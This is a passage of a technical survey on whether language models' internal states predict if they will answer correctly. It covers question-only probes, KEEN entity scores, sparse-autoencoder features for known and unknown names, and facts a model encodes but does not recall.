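Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these questions had the lowest scores, below even those the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also represents confidence. That seems plausible, but they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the direction, so these replies helped determine it. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one high-scoring wrong answer gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. All three people are very famous, so the score might equally reflect fame.

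### Learning from the better estimate

Since confidence scores tend to improve once the model has answered, one could try to teach a question-only score to predict the later one. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, does this in two steps. A first probe, the teacher, learns to predict correctness from the hidden state after the model has answered. A second, the student, sees only the state from before the answer and learns to reproduce the teacher's output $t_i$ by minimizing

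$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the student's estimate for question $i$. Once trained, the student needs only the question. These are the average AUROCs for five open models of up to 32 billion parameters:

| Questions | Probe before answering | Student | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

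On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.133 with the student, and was 0.104 after answering. Going by these averages, the student closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gaps in AUROC. (Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because of averaging over models in another way.)

It may seem odd that this works at all, because the student sees nothing that an ordinary question-only probe doesn't. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary probe tries to learn the expected value of $z$ given the early hidden state, $E[z \mid h_{\text{pre}}]$. If the teacher were ideal and the later state had lost nothing from the earlier one, its output would be $t = E[z \mid h_{\text{pre}}, h_{\text{post}}]$, and then

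$$E[t \mid h_{\text{pre}}] = E[z \mid h_{\text{pre}}]$$

So both have the same target, and with unlimited data they should produce the same result. The teacher's output likely has the advantage of being less noisy than a right-or-wrong label, which helps when examples are scarce.

Kale found that a student trained on 25 examples is better calibrated than an ordinary probe trained on the same number. However, the student's teacher had already learned from the full training set, so the student indirectly used far more graded answers. The students also generalized to new datasets of the same kind, but did much worse when moved to a different kind, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

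Kale also asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden states aren't public, to estimate their chance of success before answering. Their average AUROC on factual questions was 0.61, the same as for the much smaller open models.

### The model's own state or the question's difficulty

A probe could predict correctness well without detecting anything about what this particular model has learned, because most models fail on obscure questions and the wording often shows that a question is obscure. The text embedding's success on TriviaQA shows how well this can work. Kazei's prompt-only classifier did far worse than a probe on TriviaQA, but a good embedding probably captures more than that classifier did, such as how well known a person or place is. Whether hidden states seem to add information can therefore depend on the strength of the question-only baseline.

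A cruder example is one of Chen and colleagues' baselines, which adds up the surprisal of every token in the question and so tends to be larger for longer questions. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.636 for Phi, 0.661 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen, which is about the same as Internal Confidence for Llama and Qwen and far better for Phi. Perplexity, which removes the effect of length by averaging over the tokens, got 0.53 to 0.54. Most of the baseline's predictive power therefore apparently came from longer problems being harder. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had to draw conclusions from premises. On new kinds of data, a baseline of four difficulty features, such as the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every hidden-state probe taken before the answer.

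Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the problem a formal shape. Of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts that AUROC compares, some come from the same question and others from different ones, so if $\lambda$ is the share from the same question,

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Most studies use one attempt per question, so $\lambda$ is 0 and even a very high AUROC shows only that the score can rank questions. In a collection of 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stand-in for difficulty that ignored the solutions' text had an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads only the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all pairs but 0.496 within questions, which is about chance.

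Comparing attempts at the same question is the right test for a score based on the model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies this test to a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic puzzles, using the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appears. On a first set of questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens written so far but no measure of difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline also included features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps, and it scored 0.681 to the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the increase just included zero.

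When comparing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe still gave the correct one the higher score in 74% of 73 test pairs. A simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text scored 75%, so the information was largely available from the text. Much of it also seems to reflect how quickly an attempt reaches an answer. Over all 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt stated its answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The within-question results on GSM8K, and those with a second version of the model, were too close to chance to be conclusive.

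Comparing attempts at the same question cannot show whether a question-only score is good. The score is the same for every attempt, so all pairs are ties and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, however good the score is. The score should track difficulty, because it is meant to estimate how hard a question is for this model. Testing whether it captures anything beyond the difficulty shared with other models requires a comparison between models.

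Kadavath and colleagues made the first such comparison, using two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. They looked at TriviaQA questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B did. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model was thus more confident, by 0.06 or 0.07, on the questions that only it got right. They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B predicted A's results as well as A did (an AUROC of 0.863 for both), while A predicted B's results slightly worse than B did (0.846 against 0.872). A different model could therefore learn most of what P(IK) had learned.

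Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a larger version with probes. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly from either its own hidden states at the end of the question or those of another model reading the same question. On complete test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on factual questions, where its own states gave an AUROC about 0.02 higher. But its states were also often the best for predicting other models' success, so they may be more informative in general.

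Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage of probing a model's own states rather than another model's. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detected what one of them knew would seem to work for the other. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this set, a model's own states predicted its correctness better than the other model's states did. In a comparison that also included Qwen-3-32B, this advantage was statistically significant in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, at 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

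The paper's reported factual advantage of about 5% is a share of the gap between the rival probe's score and a perfect score. The reported figures for TriviaQA imply that the probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with 0.7 to 0.75 on the full set. A probe on a single layer chosen for its performance did somewhat better, but only reached about 0.6.

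The test also puts the probe trained on the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage. If those states reflect which questions the other model can answer, they will lead the probe to wrong predictions here, because the other model was wrong wherever the first was right. That would widen the gap between the probes even if the first model's states were uninformative. But it would still mean that hidden states contain information about which questions their own model can answer, so the experiment is decent evidence that such information exists and that it is a small part of what question-only probes normally use.

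Much of the rest seems to come from the names in the question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its nouns and named entities, then gave the models a sentence saying that the text discusses those things, without showing them what the question asked. They trained probes on this input to predict success on the original question. These probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' lead over chance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and a little over half on Mintaka, another factual dataset.

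## Estimating what a model knows about an entity from its name

Ashuach and colleagues' test suggests that most of the information a question-only probe uses comes from the names in the question. If so, one can drop the question and read only the hidden state of the name. The estimate then concerns a body of facts about an entity, such as a person, place or film, rather than one answer.

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) gave the first clear version of this idea, a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities).

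### How KEEN works

KEEN predicts the share of questions about an entity $s$ that the model answers correctly:

$$y^{(s)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 when the model's answer $\hat a_i$ matches the correct answer $a_i$ and 0 otherwise. Gottesman and Geva wrote question templates and filled them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, for 3,472 entities from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions per entity. Pythia 12B answered eight of the twelve questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for his name is 0.67. A second version of the probe predicts the share of correct claims in a biography the model writes, which was 0.74 for Washington.

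To compute a score, they run the model on "This document describes George Washington" and save the hidden states at the name's last token, where the model has processed the whole name. (The opening words are there because the first position in a text often has peculiar hidden states.) They use three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way up, which in a 32-layer model are layers 23 to 25. They rescale each number in these hidden states so that it runs from 0 to 1 across entities:

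$$\hat h = \frac{h - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

Averaging the three layers gives a vector $z$, and the score is

$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize the squared difference between $f(z)$ and $y^{(s)}$. After that, a new entity takes one run of the model and no questions at all.

### How well it predicts

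The table gives the correlation with the share of correct answers for entities that Gottesman and Geva held out of training. "Attention output" is a similar probe that reads what the last attention layer adds at the same token.

| Model | Wikipedia page views | Attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
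| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In tests on biographies with Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.77, compared with at most 0.37 for page views. A probe trained on questions also predicted the accuracy of biographies, with a correlation of about 0.6.

A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation between entities. Even a perfect estimate would have a correlation below 1 here, because five or six questions give only a rough measure of the share of questions a model can answer about an entity. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about someone, the measured share would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

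The page-view baseline is weaker than it needs to be, because this kind of correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and page views are so skewed that a few very famous entities dominate it. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report that they also tried the logarithm of popularity. KEEN still did better in every setting, but for Vicuna's biographies the margin shrank to 0.66 against 0.65. So popularity can be a much better predictor than the table suggests, at least in that setting.

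KEEN's score may partly reflect the entity's type. One version applies the logit lens to the hidden states and keeps only the 50 most influential vocabulary tokens, which still gives correlations of 0.48 to 0.64. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raise the score, while word fragments and abbreviations tend to lower it. Gottesman and Geva interpret this as a map of clusters and holes in the model's knowledge. But the questions also differ by entity type, and a football club's country is probably easier to guess from its name than a film's composer is from its title. They had no baseline that used only the entity's type, so it's unclear how much of the correlation type explains.

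They also found that the score is lower for entities about which the model answers more questions with "I don't know" or a similar reply. This is partly a result of how the target is defined, since such replies count as wrong in it.

### Teaching the model about an entity

The closest thing to a causal test is to teach the model about an entity and check whether the entity's score rises. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one at a time, then applied their previously trained KEEN probe. On average, the share of correct answers rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18.

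This shows that training on text about an entity changes the score, but not whether the change comes from learning facts or just from repeated exposure to the name. Training repeated the paragraphs 100 times, which would make the name more familiar even if the model learned no facts. Training on text that repeats the name but gives no information about the entity would help separate the two explanations.

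The fine-tuned models also got worse at questions about 256 other entities, but those entities' scores stayed about the same. (The paper's introduction says that the scores tended to fall.) Gottesman and Geva suspected that the facts were still present in the hidden states but that later layers no longer extracted them. They picked 85 entities for which accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score had barely moved, from 0.46 to 0.49. They copied each name's hidden states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers in between. On average, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level.

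So for these entities, the KEEN score reflected what was available in the name's hidden state but greatly overestimated how accurately the model would answer. Because Gottesman and Geva selected entities whose score and accuracy differed widely, the result doesn't show how common this is. *MoRFI* (2026) reports something similar for newer models that had got worse after fine-tuning on unknown facts. Adjusting single internal features recovered some right answers, and a version fine-tuned only on known facts could also give 72 to 87% of these. The section "Facts a model holds but does not produce" covers this gap between storing and recalling.

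### Features for known and unknown names

KEEN combines thousands of numbers into a graded score. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for something more like a switch. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $a_j(x)$ is the strength of direction $j$ in this hidden state. Most of these strengths are zero. Many of the directions respond to one recognizable kind of text, and researchers call them features.

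Ferrando and colleagues had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than entities in general would be. For each feature they took the share of known entities for which it was active at the name's last token and subtracted the share of unknown ones. They did this separately for the four types and kept the feature whose worst result was best:

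$$\arg\max_j\; \min_t \left(f_{j,t}^{\text{known}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}\right)$$

where $t$ is the type of entity. Swapping the two shares gives the feature for unknown names.

The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and to the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

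Ferrando and colleagues checked the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active for 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-name feature was therefore active more often in all three models, as it should be for new songs, but nearly half of the titles did not trigger it in the Gemma models. Some may have failed to do so because they have the same words as an older song title or an ordinary phrase.

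They also tested whether the features merely respond to how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous name is easy to guess. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between feature strength and token probability never exceeded 0.07. But the features are inactive on at least 97% of tokens, so the correlation over all tokens could be tiny even if predictability strongly affected the features within names, where they are supposed to work.

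### What steering the features shows

To see whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state at the name and at the closing tokens of the prompt:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They set $\alpha$ so that the addition was about twice as long as the hidden state. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model decline a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but it reduced refusals only slightly overall and didn't reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B.

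Part of the effect seems to come through attention. The unknown-name feature reduced attention from the last token to the name, particularly in the parts of the model that retrieve an entity's attributes. According to Geva and colleagues, this is the step in which the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

Such a large addition may not resemble anything the model does by itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong steering effect in Gemma 2 2B, then limited the unknown-name feature to values it takes on real questions. The refusal rate hardly changed. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one, and expressed the effect as a fraction of the natural difference:

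$$\rho = \frac{\text{refusals with the copied value} - \text{refusals without it}}{\text{refusals for unknown names} - \text{refusals for known names}}$$

For example, if a model declined 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones, and the copied value raised the rate for known names to 13%, $\rho$ would be 0.05. The measured $\rho$ was small for both published features. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate direction linked to refusal in general, so the test isn't simply insensitive.

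The results for a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown names, depended on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value along this direction had a strong effect, and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, removing it mattered more. A single feature can therefore indicate that a name is familiar without being what the model relies on to decide whether to answer, perhaps because other parts of the hidden state carry the same information.

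An experiment by Che and Li also shows that these estimates apply to a name rather than to the entity it refers to. Gemma answered more accurately when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, and setting the known-name feature for the alias to the value it had for the common name didn't restore the lost accuracy.

### When a familiar name sets off an answer

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from 2024, features that promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot" are active by default in chat. Features for familiar names suppress them, which seems to be why the model answers questions about familiar people. The model declined to name the sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown person, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When researchers strengthened the features for known names and answers in the Batkin question, the model named a sport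 apparently at random.

This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These interventions needed strengths well above the natural ones, so Che and Li's objection applies here too. Still, the case suggests how recognizing a name could lead to a false answer, a problem discussed in "Strong internal signals behind false answers".

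### Checking estimates against the training data

KEEN's question labels and Ferrando and colleagues' known and unknown groups both come from the model's answers, and a right answer doesn't prove that the model learned the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B. On logarithmic scales, the counts correlated with land area at 0.62. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore often be right by choosing the one its training text mentioned more.

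Researchers can check what a model was exposed to for the few models whose training data is public. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained probes to separate real names from invented ones in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name in samples of these names occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the main part of the training text, and the median invented name occurred 0 to 2 times. The probes read the name's last token and had an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The models still strongly preferred specific completions to safe general ones, even for invented names.

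Telling real names from invented ones is easier than estimating knowledge, because a model may have seen a name hundreds of times and still lack most facts about the entity. A probe might also detect the style of the invented names, because another language model generated them, although that model was instructed to produce names with a similar background.

Hidden states also carry information about how often a name occurred in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicted the frequency of names and pairs of names from a model's internal representations, and the same predictor worked on a second model without access to that model's counts. KEEN could therefore partly be estimating how often an entity appeared in training. Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with page views, which measure how much people read about an entity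 rather than its frequency in the training data.

Searching for a name is an unreliable way to count how often an entity appears in a model's training data. A search for "Buffalo Bills", an American football team, misses passages that call it "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) avoids this problem by labelling the mentions of entities in English Wikipedia, and trains models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The models reached 7.4% accuracy on PopQA overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often occur in the same passage. Counting only the subject's mentions would not identify these questions, since a very common name can still rarely appear near a particular answer. Frequency doesn't guarantee that a model knows a fact either, because the models both learned and forgot frequent facts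 more than rare ones during training.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, checked internal estimates against training exposure in the larger OLMo 2 models. They wrote multiple-choice questions about very frequent entities and about entities whose name appears exactly once in the training text. Their two probes score a question together with a possible answer, so they test individual facts rather than a name alone. One is a classifier that picks the highest-scoring of the four options. For the other, the paper reports the average score given to correct answers.

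| Model | Entities | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Frequent | 86.5% | 90.8% | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Seen once | 53.6% | 75.7% | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Frequent | 87.7% | 91.3% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Seen once | 60.9% | 77.5% | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Frequent | 92.2% | 93.0% | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Seen once | 68.2% | 79.4% | 0.84 |

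Ye and colleagues' main result is that the 7B model encodes rare facts with 84% separability but expresses only 54% of them. These two numbers aren't comparable, because the 84% is the average probe score for correct answers. A probe that scored every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would get the same result. In the 32B model, this average is lower for frequent entities than for rare ones, even though the model correctly answers far more questions about the frequent ones.

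The classifier's accuracy is a better figure to compare with the model's, since chance is 25% for both. For entities seen once, the classifier beats the model by 22 points at 7B and 11 points at 32B, and for frequent entities by at most 4. That fits the claim that the models hold some rare facts that they don't reliably produce. But the classifier was trained for this task, and the model's figure averages over eleven answers, ten of them sampled at random, which tends to lower it.

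The classifier may also use clues in the wording of the options. Ye and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions about events that the weights can't contain, because they happened after the models' release cutoff. They also removed every question that any of the three models could answer without seeing the options. The classifier still picked the right option 49 to 60% of the time on the set drawn from Wikipedia articles, which is well above chance, but only 28 to 41% of the time on the other set, RealTime QA. The Wikipedia result suggests that part of the classifier's success on rare entities may not come from stored facts either.

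### A high score and a missing fact

An entity score can't show which facts a model is missing, however well the score matches the training data. In Gottesman and Geva's example, KEEN might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it can't predict that the model will be unable to name the military academy he attended.

Suppose there are ten questions each about two people. The model can answer nine about the first and three about the second, and KEEN gives them perfect scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If one uses these scores to predict the individual answers, they are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Over all twenty questions there are 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so AUROC compares 96 pairs. In 63 of them the right answer has the higher score, in 3 it has the lower one, and 30 are ties, so

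$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{63 + 0.5 \times 30}{96} \approx 0.81$$

All the questions about one person share the same score, so every pair of them is tied and the AUROC within each person is exactly 0.5, even though the score looks like a good predictor of correctness.

A system that looked up facts only when the score was below 0.5 would never check the one fact the model doesn't know about the first person. It would also look up all ten facts about the second, including the three the model could have supplied. To find the missing fact, the system needs a measure that takes the question into account, such as the probes in "Predicting from the question alone whether the model will be right".

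## Facts a model holds but does not produce

Some probes predict from a question or a name whether a model will answer correctly. They are trained on whether the model's answers were right, so they can't distinguish a fact that the weights lack from one that the model failed to recall.

Separating the two requires a definition of knowing a fact without stating it. One proposal is to supply the right answer and check whether the model's internals favour it over wrong ones. Another is to give the model part of the text in which the fact originally appeared and check whether it can fill in the rest.

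### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge relative to a scoring function $S$, which uses the model to rate how likely an answer is to be right. They pair every right answer $a$ to a question $q$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The model's knowledge is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

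$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. Different wordings of the right answer count separately, so a model has to favour all of them to get the full score. The table shows invented scores for Obama's birthplace, with two right answers and three wrong ones.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
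| Honolulu | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Honolulu, Hawaii | yes | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Chicago | no | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| New York | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Los Angeles | no | 0.05 | 0.20 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. With score A, "Honolulu" ranks above New York and Los Angeles, while "Honolulu, Hawaii" ranks above none of the three, so $K_q$ is 2/6, or 0.33. With score B, "Honolulu" ranks above all three and "Honolulu, Hawaii" ranks above two, so $K_q$ is 5/6, or 0.83. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 only if every pair is in the right order, so it is 0 for both scores.

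$K_q$ is the AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. A score that only detects how hard the question is therefore can't do well on $K_q$.

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than every external score, by more than chance would explain. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities. They tested the probability of the whole answer, a version that corrects for length, and P(True), the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct. An internal score may use hidden states. Theirs was a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer.

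The study used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned, and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and a larger model judged which were right. For 64% of questions, the model hadn't produced the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

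The probe beat the best external score, which was always P(True), in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 is a relative gap of 40%.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of just 0.3% would appear at least once in 95% of sets of 1,000 samples, so the samples gave almost no evidence that the model held these answers. The probe is unlikely to have ranked them first by luck, since the paper's counts imply that questions about spouses had more than 200 different wrong candidates on average.

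A perfect ranking can still rest on small differences in score. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. $K_q$ was 0.375 for the answer's probability, 0.625 for P(True) and 1 for the probe. But the probe rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. It gave the right answers "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" scores of 0.465 and 0.080, and the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.065.

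The measured amount of hidden knowledge also depends on how one counts it. The next table shows each model's accuracy for its greedy answer, for the sampled answer the probe ranked highest, and for the answer the probe ranked highest once the candidates included the reference answer.

| Model | Greedy answer | Probe's choice | Probe's choice, reference added | Questions with a right sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
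| Llama-3-8B | 22.1% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 49.8% |

Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least from adding the reference answer, 3.9 points compared with 9.1 for Llama and 11.9 for Mistral. Its probe apparently improved the ranking of the answers but did not often put a right one first. Sampling 1,000 answers and picking one with a probe raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and the larger gains in the fourth column require someone to supply the right answer.

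### Does the probe add the knowledge?

The external scores needed no training, while the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers. The probe might therefore have learned something the model doesn't hold.

To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set, and for questions about spouses they also made sure that no training question was a test question in reverse. They trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Without this restriction, most right answers in the training set would have come from questions the model tended to get right and most wrong answers from questions it tended to get wrong, so the probe might have learned to tell those two groups of questions apart instead of telling right answers from wrong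 ones. Halving the training set barely changed the results.

These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe learned the test facts, such as who makes the B58, from its training examples. But it could have learned to use clues that have little to do with the facts. In the bus example, preferring answers that share a word with the question would produce a perfect ranking. The probe may also have learned to prefer answers that read normally, because the right answers in training were greedy outputs and the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. That preference would favor the reference answers the researchers added later, which were clean names from a database.

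One way to measure such clues is to hide the question and test the probe again. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses this kind of control on a different task, in which models judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The probe's AUROC was 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so a large part of its success came from the conclusion alone. A similar control would show how much of the hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' study depends on the question.

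That paper also argues that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, though only half were valid. Yet the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. The model's threshold was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.980 for the logit difference and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added almost nothing.

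A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in $K$, because $K$ depends only on the ranking. P(True) also compares two output logits, much like "yes" against "no", and the probe still beat it on factual questions. The logic task supplied all the premises, so it tested reasoning rather than stored facts. The warning about baselines still applies, however. Hidden knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues define it, requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, and they tested three. A better prompt for P(True), or a classifier trained on output probabilities, might close part of the gap.

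Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that probes depend on what the model has learned. In the OLMo 2 models, their linear probe gave right answers an average score of 0.71 to 0.83 when the training text mentioned the entity, and 0.51 to 0.64 when the question concerned events after the models' release cutoff. This drop would be hard to explain if the probe itself supplied the knowledge. However, as with their other averages, they do not report the scores of the wrong answers.

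Another useful check would be to repeat the ranking test with a probe on a different model's hidden states, as Ashuach and colleagues did for question-only predictions. If that probe ranked the answers equally well, the ranking might reflect associations that many models share, such as which nationality a name suggests, and would be weaker evidence of the facts a particular model holds.

### Restoring the original context

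Hidden states aren't available for most commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used behaviour alone to test whether models store facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts they collected from Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities in a passage, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson.

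To test encoding, they show the model the passage up to where the second entity appears. The passage about the band names its three other founders and breaks off after "along with bassist". The model has to continue the passage or, in a second version, answer a question about the missing name. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two are reverse questions that ask for the band.

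The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score is the share of right answers among those that the grader could mark as right or wrong:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A model passes a question if $g(q)$ is above 0.5, so five right answers out of eight are enough but four are not. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers tested recall with and without letting the model write out intermediate reasoning ("thinking") before it answered.

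| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
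| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to directly recall about a quarter to a third of all facts despite having encoded them. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share they encoded and couldn't recall directly also grew, from 13.5% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 27 billion.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules, because passing at least one of two tasks is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model passed each task with probability 0.9, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. It would be scored as encoding $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but knowing only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, even though the passage made no difference. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which shrinks this effect but doesn't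 eliminate it.

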